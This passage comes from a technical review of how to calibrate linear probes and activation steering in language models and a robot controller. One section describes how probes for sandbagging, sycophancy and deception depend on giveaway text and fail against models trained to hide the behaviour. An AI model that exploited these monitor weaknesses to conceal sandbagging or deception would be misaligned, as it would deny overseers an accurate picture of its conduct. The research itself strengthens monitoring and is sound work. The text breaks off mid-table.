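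Adding the emotion vectors to the model's activations also had different effects in the reproduction than in the original. In the original, adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's preference rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. In Llama, the "content" vector changed the ratings by −4.6 and "hostile" by +0.7, and only 3 of 35 vectors shifted preferences in the expected direction. Hong attributes this to positive emotion vectors making Llama sharply downgrade the unsafe activities in the list, which lowered the average. If so, a probe can respond to the input roughly as its name suggests even when adding the same vector affects behaviour unexpectedly.

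This report has a single author and code written by an AI coding agent, and it shows some signs of haste. The text lists 9 passes out of 11 criteria, but the summary table lists 10. Hong also chose this model after it did best in a smaller trial of several open models, so the others might well do worse. In the accompanying blog post, *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* (Hong, 2026), Hong promises to release the code and data. I think the work is decent evidence that the direction of the Tylenol response isn't peculiar to Claude, but very little evidence about its size.

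### Ratings as the reference

Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) used the same Llama model in *Stories in Space*, but they had reference values for emotion, which they got from the model itself. After each sentence of a short story, they prompted Llama to rate the story so far from 0 to 10 for happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. They averaged the possible answers, weighted by the model's probability for each, and divided by 10. For example, if the model assigns 60% probability to 7 and 40% to 8, the rating is 0.74.

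Separately, they ran the story without any question, took the activation at the last token of each sentence, and fitted linear probes to predict the ratings. At layer 9 the root-mean-square error was 0.09, a little under one point on the 10-point scale, but the predictions were systematically biased. A likely reason is that the ratings stay between 0 and 1 while a linear score can go outside that range, so a straight line fits badly near the ends.

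Bigelow and colleagues largely corrected the bias with isotonic regression. Of all the curves that never fall, it finds the one with the smallest sum of squared differences from the ratings, and it replaces each score with its value on that curve. The usual algorithm sorts the examples by score, then goes through the ratings in that order. Whenever a rating is lower than the value before it, the algorithm replaces both with their average, and it keeps merging backwards until nothing falls. Here are five invented examples:

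| Probe score | Rating | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The first two ratings are in order. The third, 0.3, is below the second, 0.4, so both become 0.35. The fourth, 0.2, is below 0.35, so the algorithm averages 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 and sets all three to 0.3. The last rating, 0.8, is higher and stays the same. If one interpolates, a new score halfway between 0.55 and 0.70 gets 0.55, the value halfway between 0.3 and 0.8.

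The correction changes how much a reading responds to an edit, as well as its level. The fitted curve is flat between raw scores of 0.25 and 0.55, so an edit that moves the raw score from 0.30 to 0.50 doesn't change the corrected reading. Because the curve never falls, the correction can't fix the order of two stories that the probe ranks the wrong way round.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the curve on their 2,500 training stories and tested it on held-out ones, which guards against overfitting. But as with the hypothetical medical reports, testing on more stories of the same kind can't show how the probe responds to the emotion alone. Bigelow and colleagues found that the activations also encode how far into the story a sentence is. If most of the stories end happily, a happiness probe could get some of its accuracy by detecting that the end is near, and isotonic regression would convert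 that into well-calibrated happiness ratings. One could test for this by rewriting the last sentence of a story at the same length so that it ends badly, and comparing the change in the corrected score with the change in the rating.

The same comparison would give the Tylenol series the reference it lacks. One could ask Llama to rate how frightening each version of the prompt is, then divide the change in the probe's score by the change in the rating to get the gain per rating point. *Meandering on Manifolds*, the interpretability company Goodfire's account of its story experiments, treats the probes' accuracy as a reason to trust the ratings. But the ratings and the probe scores come from the same network. If Llama represented 8,000 mg of Tylenol as a normal dose, both could stay low, and their agreement would hide the mistake. This doesn't matter for a probe meant to predict Llama's own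 answers, but a probe meant to track danger needs ratings from people who know the drug.

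## Belief states and birth years: accurate probes on directions the model does not use

Some probe targets have exact reference values, unlike how frightening an overdose is. Emneby and colleagues studied two such targets, the probabilities an ideal observer would assign in a small artificial process and the birth years of real people. They found that a probe can read its target almost perfectly even when changing the activation along the probe's direction barely affects the model's output.

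### A process with a computable belief

Mess3 is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between states an observer can't see and emits a visible token at each step. It has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. In the version used here, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. Each state emits its own token with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075.

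To predict the next token as well as possible, an observer needs the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. These three probabilities are the belief state, and Bayes' rule gives them exactly:

new belief in a state ∝ (probability of being in that state after the move) × (probability that the state emits the observed token)

Suppose all three states are equally likely at first. A first token A raises the belief in state A to 0.85. The process may then change state, which lowers the belief to 0.7725. A second A raises it to 0.975, but a B lowers it to 0.355. Replacing the second A with a B therefore changes the belief in state A by −0.62, to two decimals. Edits to ordinary text almost never change a quantity by such a precisely known amount.

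In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict Mess3 tokens and fitted a linear map from its 64-entry activations to the belief state. The correct beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and the map's predictions reproduced it. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal wasn't an artefact of the fitting.

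They did not test whether the network uses the directions they found. Emneby and colleagues ran that test on the same network. They recorded its activations for every sequence of one to eight tokens, 9,840 in all, and weighted each sequence by its probability. Because this covers every possible input of those lengths, a probe's accuracy can't be due to chance in which sequences were sampled.

### Birth years in Llama

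The second task comes from *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024), which looked for directions along which Llama 2 13B's activations vary together with the birth year the model gives for a person, and then shifted activations along them. For Karl Popper, who was born in 1902, increasing shifts along the first direction raised the model's answer to 1929 and eventually to 1941. Increasing shifts the other way gave 1887, 1882, 1619 and then 1888. The direction clearly affects the answer, but the response is uneven.

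Emneby and colleagues used the smaller Llama-2-7B and 8,000 prompts of the form "{name} was born in 19", so that the next token is the digit for the decade. They summarised the model's output as an expected decade, which is 2.4 if the model gives 60% to the digit 2 and 40% to the digit 3. The probe reads the layer 8 activation at the last token of the name and is trained to predict the person's true birth year, rescaled to have a variance of 1. They chose this task because Heinzerling and Inui had already shown that a usable direction exists, so if a probe's direction has no effect, the problem is probably the probe.

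### Probe loss and intervention loss

The probe loss is the mean squared difference between the score and the target. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the model's output after an activation intervention and the output that corresponds to the new target value.

For birth years, the intervention is an interchange between two people. Take a base person born in the 1920s, a source person born in the 1980s, and a direction v of length 1. The base activation keeps everything except its component along v, which takes the source's value:

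h(new) = h(base) + (v·h(source) − v·h(base)) v

If v is the direction the model uses for birth year, the expected decade should move from about 2 towards 8. For Mess3, the intervention is the smallest change in the activation that moves the probe's score to a chosen belief. The loss compares the resulting next-token probabilities with the correct ones for that belief.

They compared three ways of finding a direction. Least squares minimises only the probe loss. Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights; they tried a range of values for λ and kept the one with the lowest intervention loss. Distributed alignment search (DAS) minimises only the intervention loss. It starts from a random direction, performs interchanges, and adjusts the direction by gradient descent until the loss stops falling, so it serves as a reference for what a linear intervention at that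 point in the network can achieve. On Mess3, each method finds a plane instead of a single direction, because three probabilities that sum to 1 can vary in two ways.

### Why least squares favours quiet directions

The difference between least squares and ridge is easiest to see in terms of principal components. These are perpendicular directions chosen so that the activation's coordinates along them are uncorrelated across the dataset. Let z be the coordinate along one component and f the target, both with their means subtracted. Since the coordinates are uncorrelated, the weight on each component can be found separately, by minimising

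Σ (w z − f)² + λ w²

over the n examples. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = Σ z f ÷ (Σ z² + λ), and dividing the top and bottom by n gives

w = covariance of z and f ÷ (variance of z + λ/n)

Least squares is the case λ = 0. It divides by the variance alone, so a component that hardly varies can get an enormous weight from a tiny covariance. Here are two invented components, one loud and one quiet, with a target variance of 1:

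| | Loud component | Quiet component |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Covariance with target | 0.9 | 0.001 |
| Least-squares weight | 0.9 | 10 |
| Ridge weight, λ/n = 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.004 |

The quiet component has 99% of the least-squares probe's squared weight, but its coordinate barely changes, so most of the variation in the probe's score comes from the loud component and only about 1% from the quiet one. The smallest change in the activation that raises the score by 1 moves the loud component by only 0.009 for the least-squares probe, compared with 1.4 for the ridge probe. If the network uses only the loud component, the least-squares intervention will have almost no effect.

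The tiny covariance may be only sampling noise. In a sample of n examples, a component z that is unrelated to the target f still has a covariance with it of typical size σ(z) σ(f) ÷ √n, where σ is the standard deviation. Its least-squares weight is then about σ(f) ÷ (σ(z) √n), which grows without limit as σ(z) shrinks. With 8,000 examples and a target variance of 1, the weight is about 0.01 if the component's standard deviation is 1, and 1.1 if it is 0.01.

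Llama has 4,096 components of this kind to fit. Even if they were all noise, they would account for about half of the variance in the 8,000 birth years (4,096 ÷ 8,000). In a split-half test, 3,976 of the 4,096 components had a covariance within three standard errors of zero.

### The results on both tasks

| | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3, least squares | 0.0000946 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
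| Mess3, ridge | 0.00399 | 0.00195 | 28.9° |
| Mess3, DAS | 0.00321 | 0.00188 | – |
| Llama, least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama, ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Llama, DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | – |

(DAS has no probe of its own, so its probe loss is that of a linear readout fitted afterwards to the directions it found.)

On Mess3, the ridge probe's readings have about 42 times the mean squared error of the least-squares probe's, but its interventions are about 110 times better. On Llama, intervening along the least-squares direction gives a loss of 13.7, the same as not intervening. Ridge and DAS roughly halve that loss.

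Even with DAS, the expected decade is off by about 2.5 decades (the square root of 6.4). Some of that error must come from the model's uncertainty about when people were born, which no interchange can remove. The DAS direction also predicts the birth year poorly. Its probe loss of 0.689 means it accounts for only about 31% of the variance, compared with 75% for ridge. The best direction for changing an answer can therefore be quite different from the best one for reading it.

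On Llama, an ordinary held-out test would have revealed the problem with the least-squares probe. When both probes were fitted on 80% of the prompts, the least-squares probe's loss was 0.05 on those prompts and 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge probe's was 0.27 and 0.28. A held-out test does not reveal the problem on Mess3, where the least-squares probe was still about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe on sequences left out of the fit.

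Components that have no effect individually might have one in combination, so Emneby and colleagues also ran DAS on only the 100 Llama components with the largest least-squares weights, and on the seven Mess3 components that held over 99.9% of the squared weight. DAS found no direction with a real effect in either set. They also checked that ridge doesn't simply choose whatever varies most. In Llama, the ridge direction has little weight on the highest-variance component, whose variance is about 6,700 times the variance along the ridge direction.

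The comparison slightly favours ridge because its penalty was chosen using the same intervention loss that the table reports. But choosing among about a dozen penalties can't plausibly explain a factor of 110.

### Ridge lowers the gain

The ridge penalty worsens calibration by shrinking the probe's weights. Suppose the target is exactly the coordinate along one component with variance 1, so the covariance between the component and the target is also 1. Least squares gives a weight of 1. With λ/n = 0.25, ridge gives 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8, so the score moves by 4 when the target changes by 5. We can measure this gain of 0.8 with a known input change, then divide by it to recover the 5. Without the same correction, steering to raise the score by 1 moves the component by 1.25, which is 25% too far.

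A single correction works here because only one component carries the target. Ridge shrinks low-variance components more than high-variance ones. With the same penalty, a component with variance 0.25 keeps only half of its least-squares weight. If two kinds of edit move the activation along components with different variances, they need different corrections. In the Llama experiment, λ was 10,000 and λ/n was 1.25, so a component with variance 1.25 kept half its weight and one with variance 0.01 kept less than 1%.

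Rescaling the probe doesn't correct its direction. Multiplying every weight by the same constant leaves v unchanged, so the interchange produces the same output and the loss stays at 13.7. Pushing the activation a thousand times as far along the least-squares direction would take it to values that never occur naturally, and any effect on the output might come from pathways the network doesn't normally use.

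### Passing an input calibration

Emneby and colleagues didn't calibrate their probes with input changes, but we can infer that the Mess3 least-squares probe would pass this test, even though moving activations along its direction barely changes the next-token prediction. Both versions of any edited sequence are among the 9,840 inputs, and the probe's typical error on these is about 0.01. When the second token changes from A to B, the score for state A should therefore fall by about 0.62, giving a gain very close to 1. Held-out edits should give a similar gain, except perhaps where they produce rare sequences, which had little weight in the fit.

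This is not a contradiction. By the formula for w, removing the penalty never reduces the weight on any component, so the least-squares probe weights the loud components at least as heavily as the ridge probe does. When a token changes, the activation moves mainly along the loud components, and the score changes with it. When a researcher moves the activation along w, it moves mainly along the quiet components. An input calibration is therefore evidence that the score tracks the belief, but not that the network's output depends on the direction w.

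An accurate probe may be enough for a monitor that only has to report a quantity. Someone who wants to steer the model with the probe, or to argue that the model bases its answer on what the probe reads, also needs to intervene on the activations.

Large weights on components that vary little can also make the probe's score sensitive to small disturbances. On Mess3, the belief varies by tenths, while the activation's standard deviation along the least-squares direction is only about 0.0001, so moving one unit along that direction changes the score by thousands. A disturbance of 0.001 along it would shift the score by several units on a 0-to-1 scale. Running the network at lower numerical precision might cause such a disturbance, and a calibration done at full precision would then no longer apply.

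A better way of fitting a direction doesn't guarantee that the direction will steer the model. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways of choosing a direction to make a model answer more questions correctly, including the weight vector of a probe for correctness and the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers. None consistently changed the success rate on held-out questions, although the tests were small. The difference between averages doesn't inflate quiet components, so the problem described above can't explain its failure. A simpler explanation is that a right answer depends on many separate computations, and changing the activations along one direction can't supply them all.

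### Checking the intervention

Activation interventions can also fail by leaving part of the old value in place or by changing other properties along with the target. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2025) measured both problems using sentences like "the boy with the keys … the door", where the model has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The intervention is supposed to make the model treat the subject, "boy", as plural without affecting how it represents "keys".

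They trained separate probes to check the result. Completeness measures how close the check probe's answer for the target comes to the intended one. If the intended answer is "plural" and the check probe gives it a probability of 0.9 after the intervention, completeness is 0.9. Selectivity measures how little the answer for the other noun changes, with 1 meaning no change. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. For example, a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 give a reliability of 0.64.

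Across six methods and five language models (BERT, GPT-2 and three sizes of Pythia), stronger interventions were generally more complete but less selective. AlterRep, a linear method that pushes the activation across the boundaries of a set of linear probes, had a best reliability between 0.43 in GPT-2 and 0.84 in BERT. Methods that follow the gradient of a nonlinear probe reached 0.92 to 0.98 in the other four models but only 0.51 to 0.55 in BERT.

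Using probes to check interventions that other probes guided is somewhat circular. The gradient methods come from adversarial attacks, which look for small changes that fool a classifier, and such changes often fool other classifiers too. Two results from Canby and colleagues partly answer this worry. The methods ranked much the same with linear check probes, and more complete interventions had a larger effect on the model's choice of verb. However, the gradient methods affected that choice most at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where they disturbed the other noun more. A large change in the output is therefore weak evidence that an intervention changed only its target.

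The interchange is unlikely to explain why the least-squares direction failed, because the same procedure worked with the ridge and DAS directions. Their success is less certain, because an interchange between two people might change nationality or occupation as well as birth year, and the model could infer the decade partly from those. One could check this by asking the model about the base person's occupation before and after the interchange. Emneby and colleagues copy values from real activations, which avoids extreme values along v but can still create combinations of values that no real person's name produces.

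### Limits of the two testbeds

The evidence on language models comes from one property in one model from 2023. The derivation covers probes for numerical targets, whereas most probes are logistic classifiers for yes-or-no targets. It shows only that least squares tends to favour quiet directions. The evidence that ridge lands close to the directions the network uses is empirical and comes from these two tasks, and a network could use a quiet direction elsewhere.

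In Mess3, with three states and three tokens, the next-token probabilities are an invertible linear function of the belief, so each determines the other. Emneby and colleagues also intervene just before the network produces those probabilities, so a direction that works there may represent the coming prediction, with no separate belief behind it. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) addresses this problem in larger models by changing beliefs without changing the next-token probabilities, which is impossible in Mess3. It reports that these changes still have a distinctive effect on later representations.

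Another process that Shai and colleagues studied would make a better test. It emits two random bits followed by a third that depends on them, and many of its 36 belief states imply the same next-token probabilities. The network represents those states differently, but a probe can read the belief accurately only from all the layers together, so an intervention would have to change several layers at once.

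## Robot task progress and missing text: probes that respond to the wrong input

The least-squares probe for belief states would pass a calibration with input edits because its score changes with the belief. Other probes fail at that first step, like the hypothetical one that predicted a medical report's severity from its length alone. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of this failure in a robot controller, described in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*.

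### Progress on a robot's task

Bhardwaj and colleagues used π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA) from the company Physical Intelligence. A VLA is a network that controls a robot. π0.5 takes in camera images, the robot's state (such as the position of its arm) and a written instruction, and outputs a short sequence of movements. Like many VLAs, it combines a general model for images and text with a smaller network that generates the movements. Their version was trained on ten tasks from the VLABench simulator, such as putting a named fruit on a plate, with 500 recorded demonstrations of each.

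The probe's target is task progress, which they define as

τ = 1 − t/T

where t is the current time step and T is the length of the demonstration. Despite its name, τ is the fraction of time remaining, so it falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. The label comes straight from the clock, which makes it free, but it also counts a robot that hesitates for ten steps as ten steps nearer to finishing.

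A linear probe predicted τ with an R² of 0.95 from activations in the first layer of the model's language part, averaged over all image and text tokens. If the labels are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that corresponds to a typical error of about 0.06, or 6% of the demonstration.

For the input intervention, Bhardwaj and colleagues changed "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate", kept the images and robot state the same, and ran the network again. If the arm is already holding the pear over the plate, the pear task is nearly finished but the apple task has barely begun, so τ should jump from near 0 to near 1. The probe's score hardly moved. They conclude that the probe probably relies on the images alone. It could learn to do this because the arm in the training data was always carrying out its instruction.

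### Dividing by almost nothing

Rescaling can't repair this probe. Suppose the swap should raise τ by 0.5 but raises the score by only 0.005 (both numbers are invented). The gain is then 0.01, and dividing by it multiplies every score by 100. The typical error of 0.06 becomes 6, on a quantity that runs from 0 to 1. The correction factor is also unreliable. If the standard error of the gain is 0.01, the true gain could easily be zero or slightly negative.

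Division would also make correct readings wrong. The probe responds correctly to the images, so a robot that advanced by 0.1 would appear to have advanced by 10.

The gain is proportional to w·d, where w is the probe's weight vector and d is the vector by which the swap moves the activation. A near-zero gain means that w is almost perpendicular to d. Making w longer doesn't change the angle, so the fix is to fit a new probe with a different direction. Dividing by the gain doesn't change the ratio of gain to noise, so a small gain is harmless only if the noise is even smaller.

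### Refitting on swapped instructions

To get a new direction, Bhardwaj and colleagues reran the network on each time step with at least five different nouns swapped in. They labelled all the resulting activations τ = 1, meaning no progress on the new task, and added them to the training data.

Adding them was not enough. Since every swapped activation had the same label, the probe could fit them by shifting its output as a whole, and its scores for the original and swapped instructions barely separated. The solution was a contrastive objective, which compares the two activations from the same time step, z for the original instruction and z′ for the swapped one:

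penalty = max(0, m + φ(z) − φ(z′))²

Here φ is the probe's raw output and m is a margin. The penalty is zero when φ is at least m higher for the swapped instruction than for the original. Halfway through a demonstration m is 1.5, so a difference of 1 gives a penalty of 0.25. The margin grows from 0.5 at the start to 2.5 at the end, because the pear and apple tasks look much the same at first.

This penalty constrains only the difference between two outputs, so both could drift to any level. A second term therefore uses an S-shaped curve to map each output to a value between 0 and 1, and pulls that value towards its label. Giving this term more weight makes the probe better at tracking progress but less sensitive to the instruction.

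Bhardwaj and colleagues fitted such a probe at every layer. In layers 0 to 4, the probes did not respond to the swap, and their R² was below zero, which is worse than always guessing the mean. Sensitivity and accuracy both appeared around layers 5 and 6. In the middle layers, the average difference between the swapped and original scores was about 0.30, and R² was 0.33 to 0.39.

Probes probably fail in early layers because the network hasn't yet combined the noun with the scene. If the activation were the sum of a noun part and an image part, no linear probe could pass. To pass, a probe has to score "apple" higher than "pear" when the arm is moving a pear, and "pear" higher than "apple" when it is moving an apple. But in a sum, each noun adds the same amount to the score whatever the image shows, so changing the image can't change which noun scores higher.

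Under the assigned labels, the swap changes τ by 0 at the start of a demonstration and by 1 at the end, or 0.5 on average. If the difference of 0.30 is in the same units, the gain is about 0.6, which is large enough to divide by. The new probe was less accurate, however. At layer 10, which they chose, its R² on ordinary instructions was 0.33, which raises the typical error from about 0.06 to about 0.24 of the demonstration. They consider the stronger response to the swap worth the loss of accuracy, which they attribute partly to the noisy labels and partly to layer 10, where progress is harder to read in any case. Because the ordinary probe read layer 0, the comparison can't separate the effect of the new training from that of the new layer.

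### The label for a swapped instruction

Bhardwaj and colleagues admit that τ = 1 is a proxy. True progress on a swapped task is hard to define, and measuring it would require running the robot separately on that task. The "known change" in this calibration is therefore an assumption. A robot holding a pear has to put it down before it can fetch the apple, which could take longer than starting afresh, while a robot that happens to be near the apple has already made some progress.

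A constant label also lets a probe pass without measuring progress on the new task. A probe that detected any mismatch between the instruction and the arm's movements would give every swap a high score. To rule this out, one could use scenes in which the new task is partly done and base the reference value on the time a person or a scripted controller needs to finish it.

The model itself couldn't supply that reference. When Bhardwaj and colleagues swapped the noun in the fruit task and let the robot act, it reached for the original fruit, the pear, in all ten episodes. That makes it less clear that the ordinary probe was wrong. If progress means the time until the robot finishes what it is doing, the probe was right not to respond, since the robot's target hadn't changed. But someone who wants to know when a robot is fetching the wrong thing needs a measure of progress on the instruction,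 and the probe was wrong about that.

Weak responses to instructions are common in these models. In *LangForce* (2026), a controller trained without any instructions succeeded on 44.6% of attempts at familiar tasks, compared with 47.8% for one with instructions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) found that the part of π0.5 that generates movements responded relatively little when the instruction named an object that wasn't there, but strongly when "left" was changed to "right". Reversing a direction might therefore be a better test edit for this model than swapping a noun.

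### Removing the text that gives a behaviour away

The progress probe fails to use text that it should use. A probe can also fail in the opposite way, by depending on text that merely accompanies the target. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examines this second failure in language models. It tests probes for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. The model's instructions or written reasoning can state the behaviour outright, so the study filters out such text and tests how well the probes still detect the behaviour.

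The measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen example with the behaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. A perfect probe gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. Filtering lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting.

If the filter leaves the target unchanged, any shift in the score is cross-sensitivity. AUROC doesn't measure that shift because it depends only on the order of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten, for example, wouldn't change it. The fall in AUROC shows that the missing text helped the probes rank examples, but we can't calculate a gain from it.

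Deleting "do badly on this test" may remove the model's reason to sandbag as well as the clue. If the model then stops sandbagging, a good probe should respond less. The study partly addresses this problem by using models trained to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, AUROC was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging (close to chance), compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered tests. However, a model with a trained habit may represent the behaviour differently from a model following an instruction, which could explain some of the drop.

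*The Illusion of Intent* reports a larger drop for probes that detect malicious prompts, from an AUROC of 1.0 to below 0.10 after removing the most predictive words. A probe with no information left would score 0.5. A score below 0.10 means the probe ranks nearly all the malicious prompts lower than the harmless ones, so removing the words must have reversed the signal rather than just deleted it.

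More varied training data can help here too. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) added texts in four styles, including pirate and poetic, to a deception probe's training data and tested the probe on four held-out styles. In a 27-billion-parameter model, the new probe reached an AUROC of 0.983 on the held-out styles. The size of the improvement is unclear, because the paper gives 0.485 for the standard probe but also reports an improvement of only 0.062, which would imply a starting point of about 0.92.

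### Deleting the rule

A compliance detector is meant to judge whether a case breaks a written rule, so its answer should depend on the rule as well as the case. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, audited such detectors, including a linear probe whose direction is the difference between the average activations for compliant and violating texts. The probe's mean AUROC over 20 regulatory domains was 0.952 with the correct rule in the text, and 0.955 both with the rule deleted and with a rule from an unrelated domain in its place.

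They refitted the probe for each of these conditions, so the result shows that the rule isn't needed to predict the labels in this dataset. To measure directly how one fixed probe responds to a change of rule, they wrote 208 pairs in which the case stays the same and the rule changes from permissive to prohibitive. The existing probe's AUROC on these pairs was 0.502.

Refitting on these pairs raised the AUROC to 0.736, and to 0.874 with logistic regression. That looks like a successful repair, but in this set a prohibitive rule always means a violation, so the new probe could pass by recognising prohibitive rules without considering the case. Sadhu and colleagues therefore built a set in which neither the rule nor the case predicts the answer alone. One example concerns simplified checks on dormant bank accounts, each with a balance of $2,500:

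| | Retail account | Institutional account |
|---|---|---|
| Limits: retail $1,000, institutional $5,000 | Violation | Allowed |
| Limits: retail $5,000, institutional $1,000 | Allowed | Violation |

On 200 such sets of four, the best refitted linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.616, and a small neural network reached 0.670. A language model that reasoned step by step before answering reached 0.849 on a subset, so the task is solvable.

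The reason is much the same as in the early layers of π0.5. Swapping the limits has to raise the score for one account and lower it for the other. A score that is the sum of a rule part and a case part can't do this. If the network hasn't computed the answer by the token where the probe reads, refitting can't find a direction for it.

### When the giveaway text is present

A probe that reads explicit text can still be useful if that text will be present when the probe is used. If a prompt tells a model to sandbag, an alarm based on that prompt is correct. Probes also need little extra compute because they reuse activations the model has already computed, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that they often detect misuse earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that read the text.

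The ordinary progress probe is useful in the same limited way. In *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a monitor compares the probe's reading with the time a successful attempt normally has left and raises an alarm when the robot falls behind. In simulation, the monitor separated failed from successful attempts with an AUROC of 0.909, but it would probably miss a robot that smoothly delivers the wrong fruit, because the images would show normal progress.

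But if the text is enough, a probe has to be compared with simpler ways of reading it. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors, which were small add-on networks rather than linear probes, to detect whether a hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer. Monitors that used activations from the original run beat the best monitors that used a reworded or reformatted transcript by at most 0.014 in AUROC, so most of the monitors' success didn't depend on the original activations. *Structured but Silent* (2026) found a larger advantage for probes that predict what capabilities a request calls for. When the wording was misleading, the probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers that saw only the text.

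Explicit text can also mislead a probe. According to *Position* (2026), deception probes often raise false alarms when a model is openly sarcastic, recites an actor's lines or translates someone else's lie. A monitor for hidden behaviour is needed most when the text does not reveal that behaviour. More powerful probes may do better in such cases. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report in *Telling FIBS* that a large nonlinear probe distinguished true from false denials of a hidden goal almost perfectly, in transcripts with the same structure.

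## Single neurons given a unit and a noise floor

The robot probe's score "hardly moved" when the instruction changed from pear to apple. Whether a small movement counts as a response depends on how much the score moves when nothing relevant has changed. Wilam measures that background variation for single neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a small open model that writes code. The model has 147,456 neurons across its 24 layers, and each outputs one number at each token.

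### A declared population of prompts

Wilam studies which neurons respond to a given Python construct, such as a `for` loop. The answer depends on the prompts. A few hand-written loops may all be short and use similar names, while a sample of real code mixes many factors in unknown proportions. Wilam instead lists the factors that can vary around the construct, including names, numbers, nesting, length and neighbouring constructs. A program then draws a value for each factor at the frequency found in 253,398 public Python files and logs every draw.

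Each construct has two sets of prompts. Set A contains the construct used as code, and set B contains the same word elsewhere, such as "for" in a comment or a string. Subtracting the response to B from the response to A removes the response to the word itself. A third set, C, contains ordinary code and is shared by all constructs. Wilam built sets for 188 constructs and kept the 169 whose first token was nearly always the same.

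Unlike the Spanish sentences, the prompts in A have no partners in B, so the effects of the surroundings cancel only on average, and only if both sets have the same mixture of surroundings. The mixtures differed for the eight constructs that can contain other statements. For each of these eight, the largest difference in how often a neighbouring construct appeared was between 19 and 68 percentage points, above the planned limit of 15. Their readings therefore partly reflect the neighbouring constructs.

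### The unit

A rise of 0.5 may be large for one neuron and trivial for another. Wilam therefore converts each output x to

z = (x − μ₀) ÷ σ₀

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation on ordinary code. These depend on the position in the prompt, so there is a separate pair for each of 20 kinds of position. The neuron's reading is its average z over set A minus its average over set B, and the readings of all the neurons together form the calibrated concept profile.

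Suppose a neuron has a mean activation of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on ordinary code. It averages 4.5 at real loops and 3.5 at the word "for" elsewhere, which are 3 and 1 standard deviations above its mean. The reading is the difference, 2, so the neuron's response to real loops is two standard deviations higher than its response to the word alone.

The neurons with large readings seem to matter for the model's predictions. Wilam set the top 5% to zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting tokens that the grammar determines. In 14 of 16 constructs, at the end of the main training run, this did more damage than zeroing random sets of the same size did on average.

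The unit can change during training, however. Between the first saved checkpoint and the end of that run, the overall size of the `for` profile fell from 184.5 to 96.0 in raw outputs but rose from 239.6 to 251.5 in standardised units, because the neurons' ordinary spread shrank. Wilam therefore compares sizes across checkpoints in raw units. A gain expressed in standard deviations of a probe's score would have the same problem after a model update.

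### From a profile to a linear probe

A profile is a list of differences between averages, one per neuron, and a short calculation turns it into a probe. Multiplying it by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix gives the direction of a mass-mean probe, as Wilam points out:

w = Σ⁻¹δ

where δ is the profile and Σ the covariance matrix, both in the same units.

If two uncorrelated neurons have raw differences of 2 and 1 and variances of 4 and 0.25, their weights are 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 and 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4. The probe's score is then on average 0.5 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 5 higher in set A than in set B. This difference is the probe's gain for switching from the word alone to the construct. The second neuron contributes 4 of the 5 although its raw difference is smaller, because dividing by the variance gives more weight to neurons with low variance, much as least squares does.

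Wilam doesn't build or calibrate such a probe. The covariance matrix of a layer's 6,144 neurons would have no inverse if it were estimated from only one construct's 2,880 prompts, so the probe would need more data or a correction like the ridge penalty.

### Two draws and a noise floor

To find out how much of a profile is accidental, Wilam draws all the prompts twice. The two draws share eight basic versions of each construct, called cores, but have different surroundings. The distance between the resulting profiles is

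d = √(2(1 − cos))

where cos is their cosine similarity. The median cosine was 0.986, which gives a distance of about 0.17. Wilam uses each construct's own distance as its unit of noise, so a difference of three units is three times what new surroundings produce by themselves.

In these units, a typical profile moved by 8.56 between the first two checkpoints, which were 1,000 training steps apart, and by 3.56 over a later 1,000-step interval. The method can therefore detect change over 1,000 steps for nearly every construct, and the shortest interval it can resolve must be less than that. An ordinary linear probe was not useful for measuring this change because its accuracy barely varied. Its median accuracy at distinguishing set A from set B was at least 0.998 at every trained checkpoint tested.

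The distance d ignores overall size. If every reading doubled, the cosine would stay at 1. A gain is all about size, so calibrating a probe requires a noise floor in units of the score. In this invented example, someone makes edits of three sizes and measures the average change in a probe's score, using two independent draws of surrounding text:

| Known change in target | Score change, first draw | Score change, second draw | Gains |
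|---|---|---|---|
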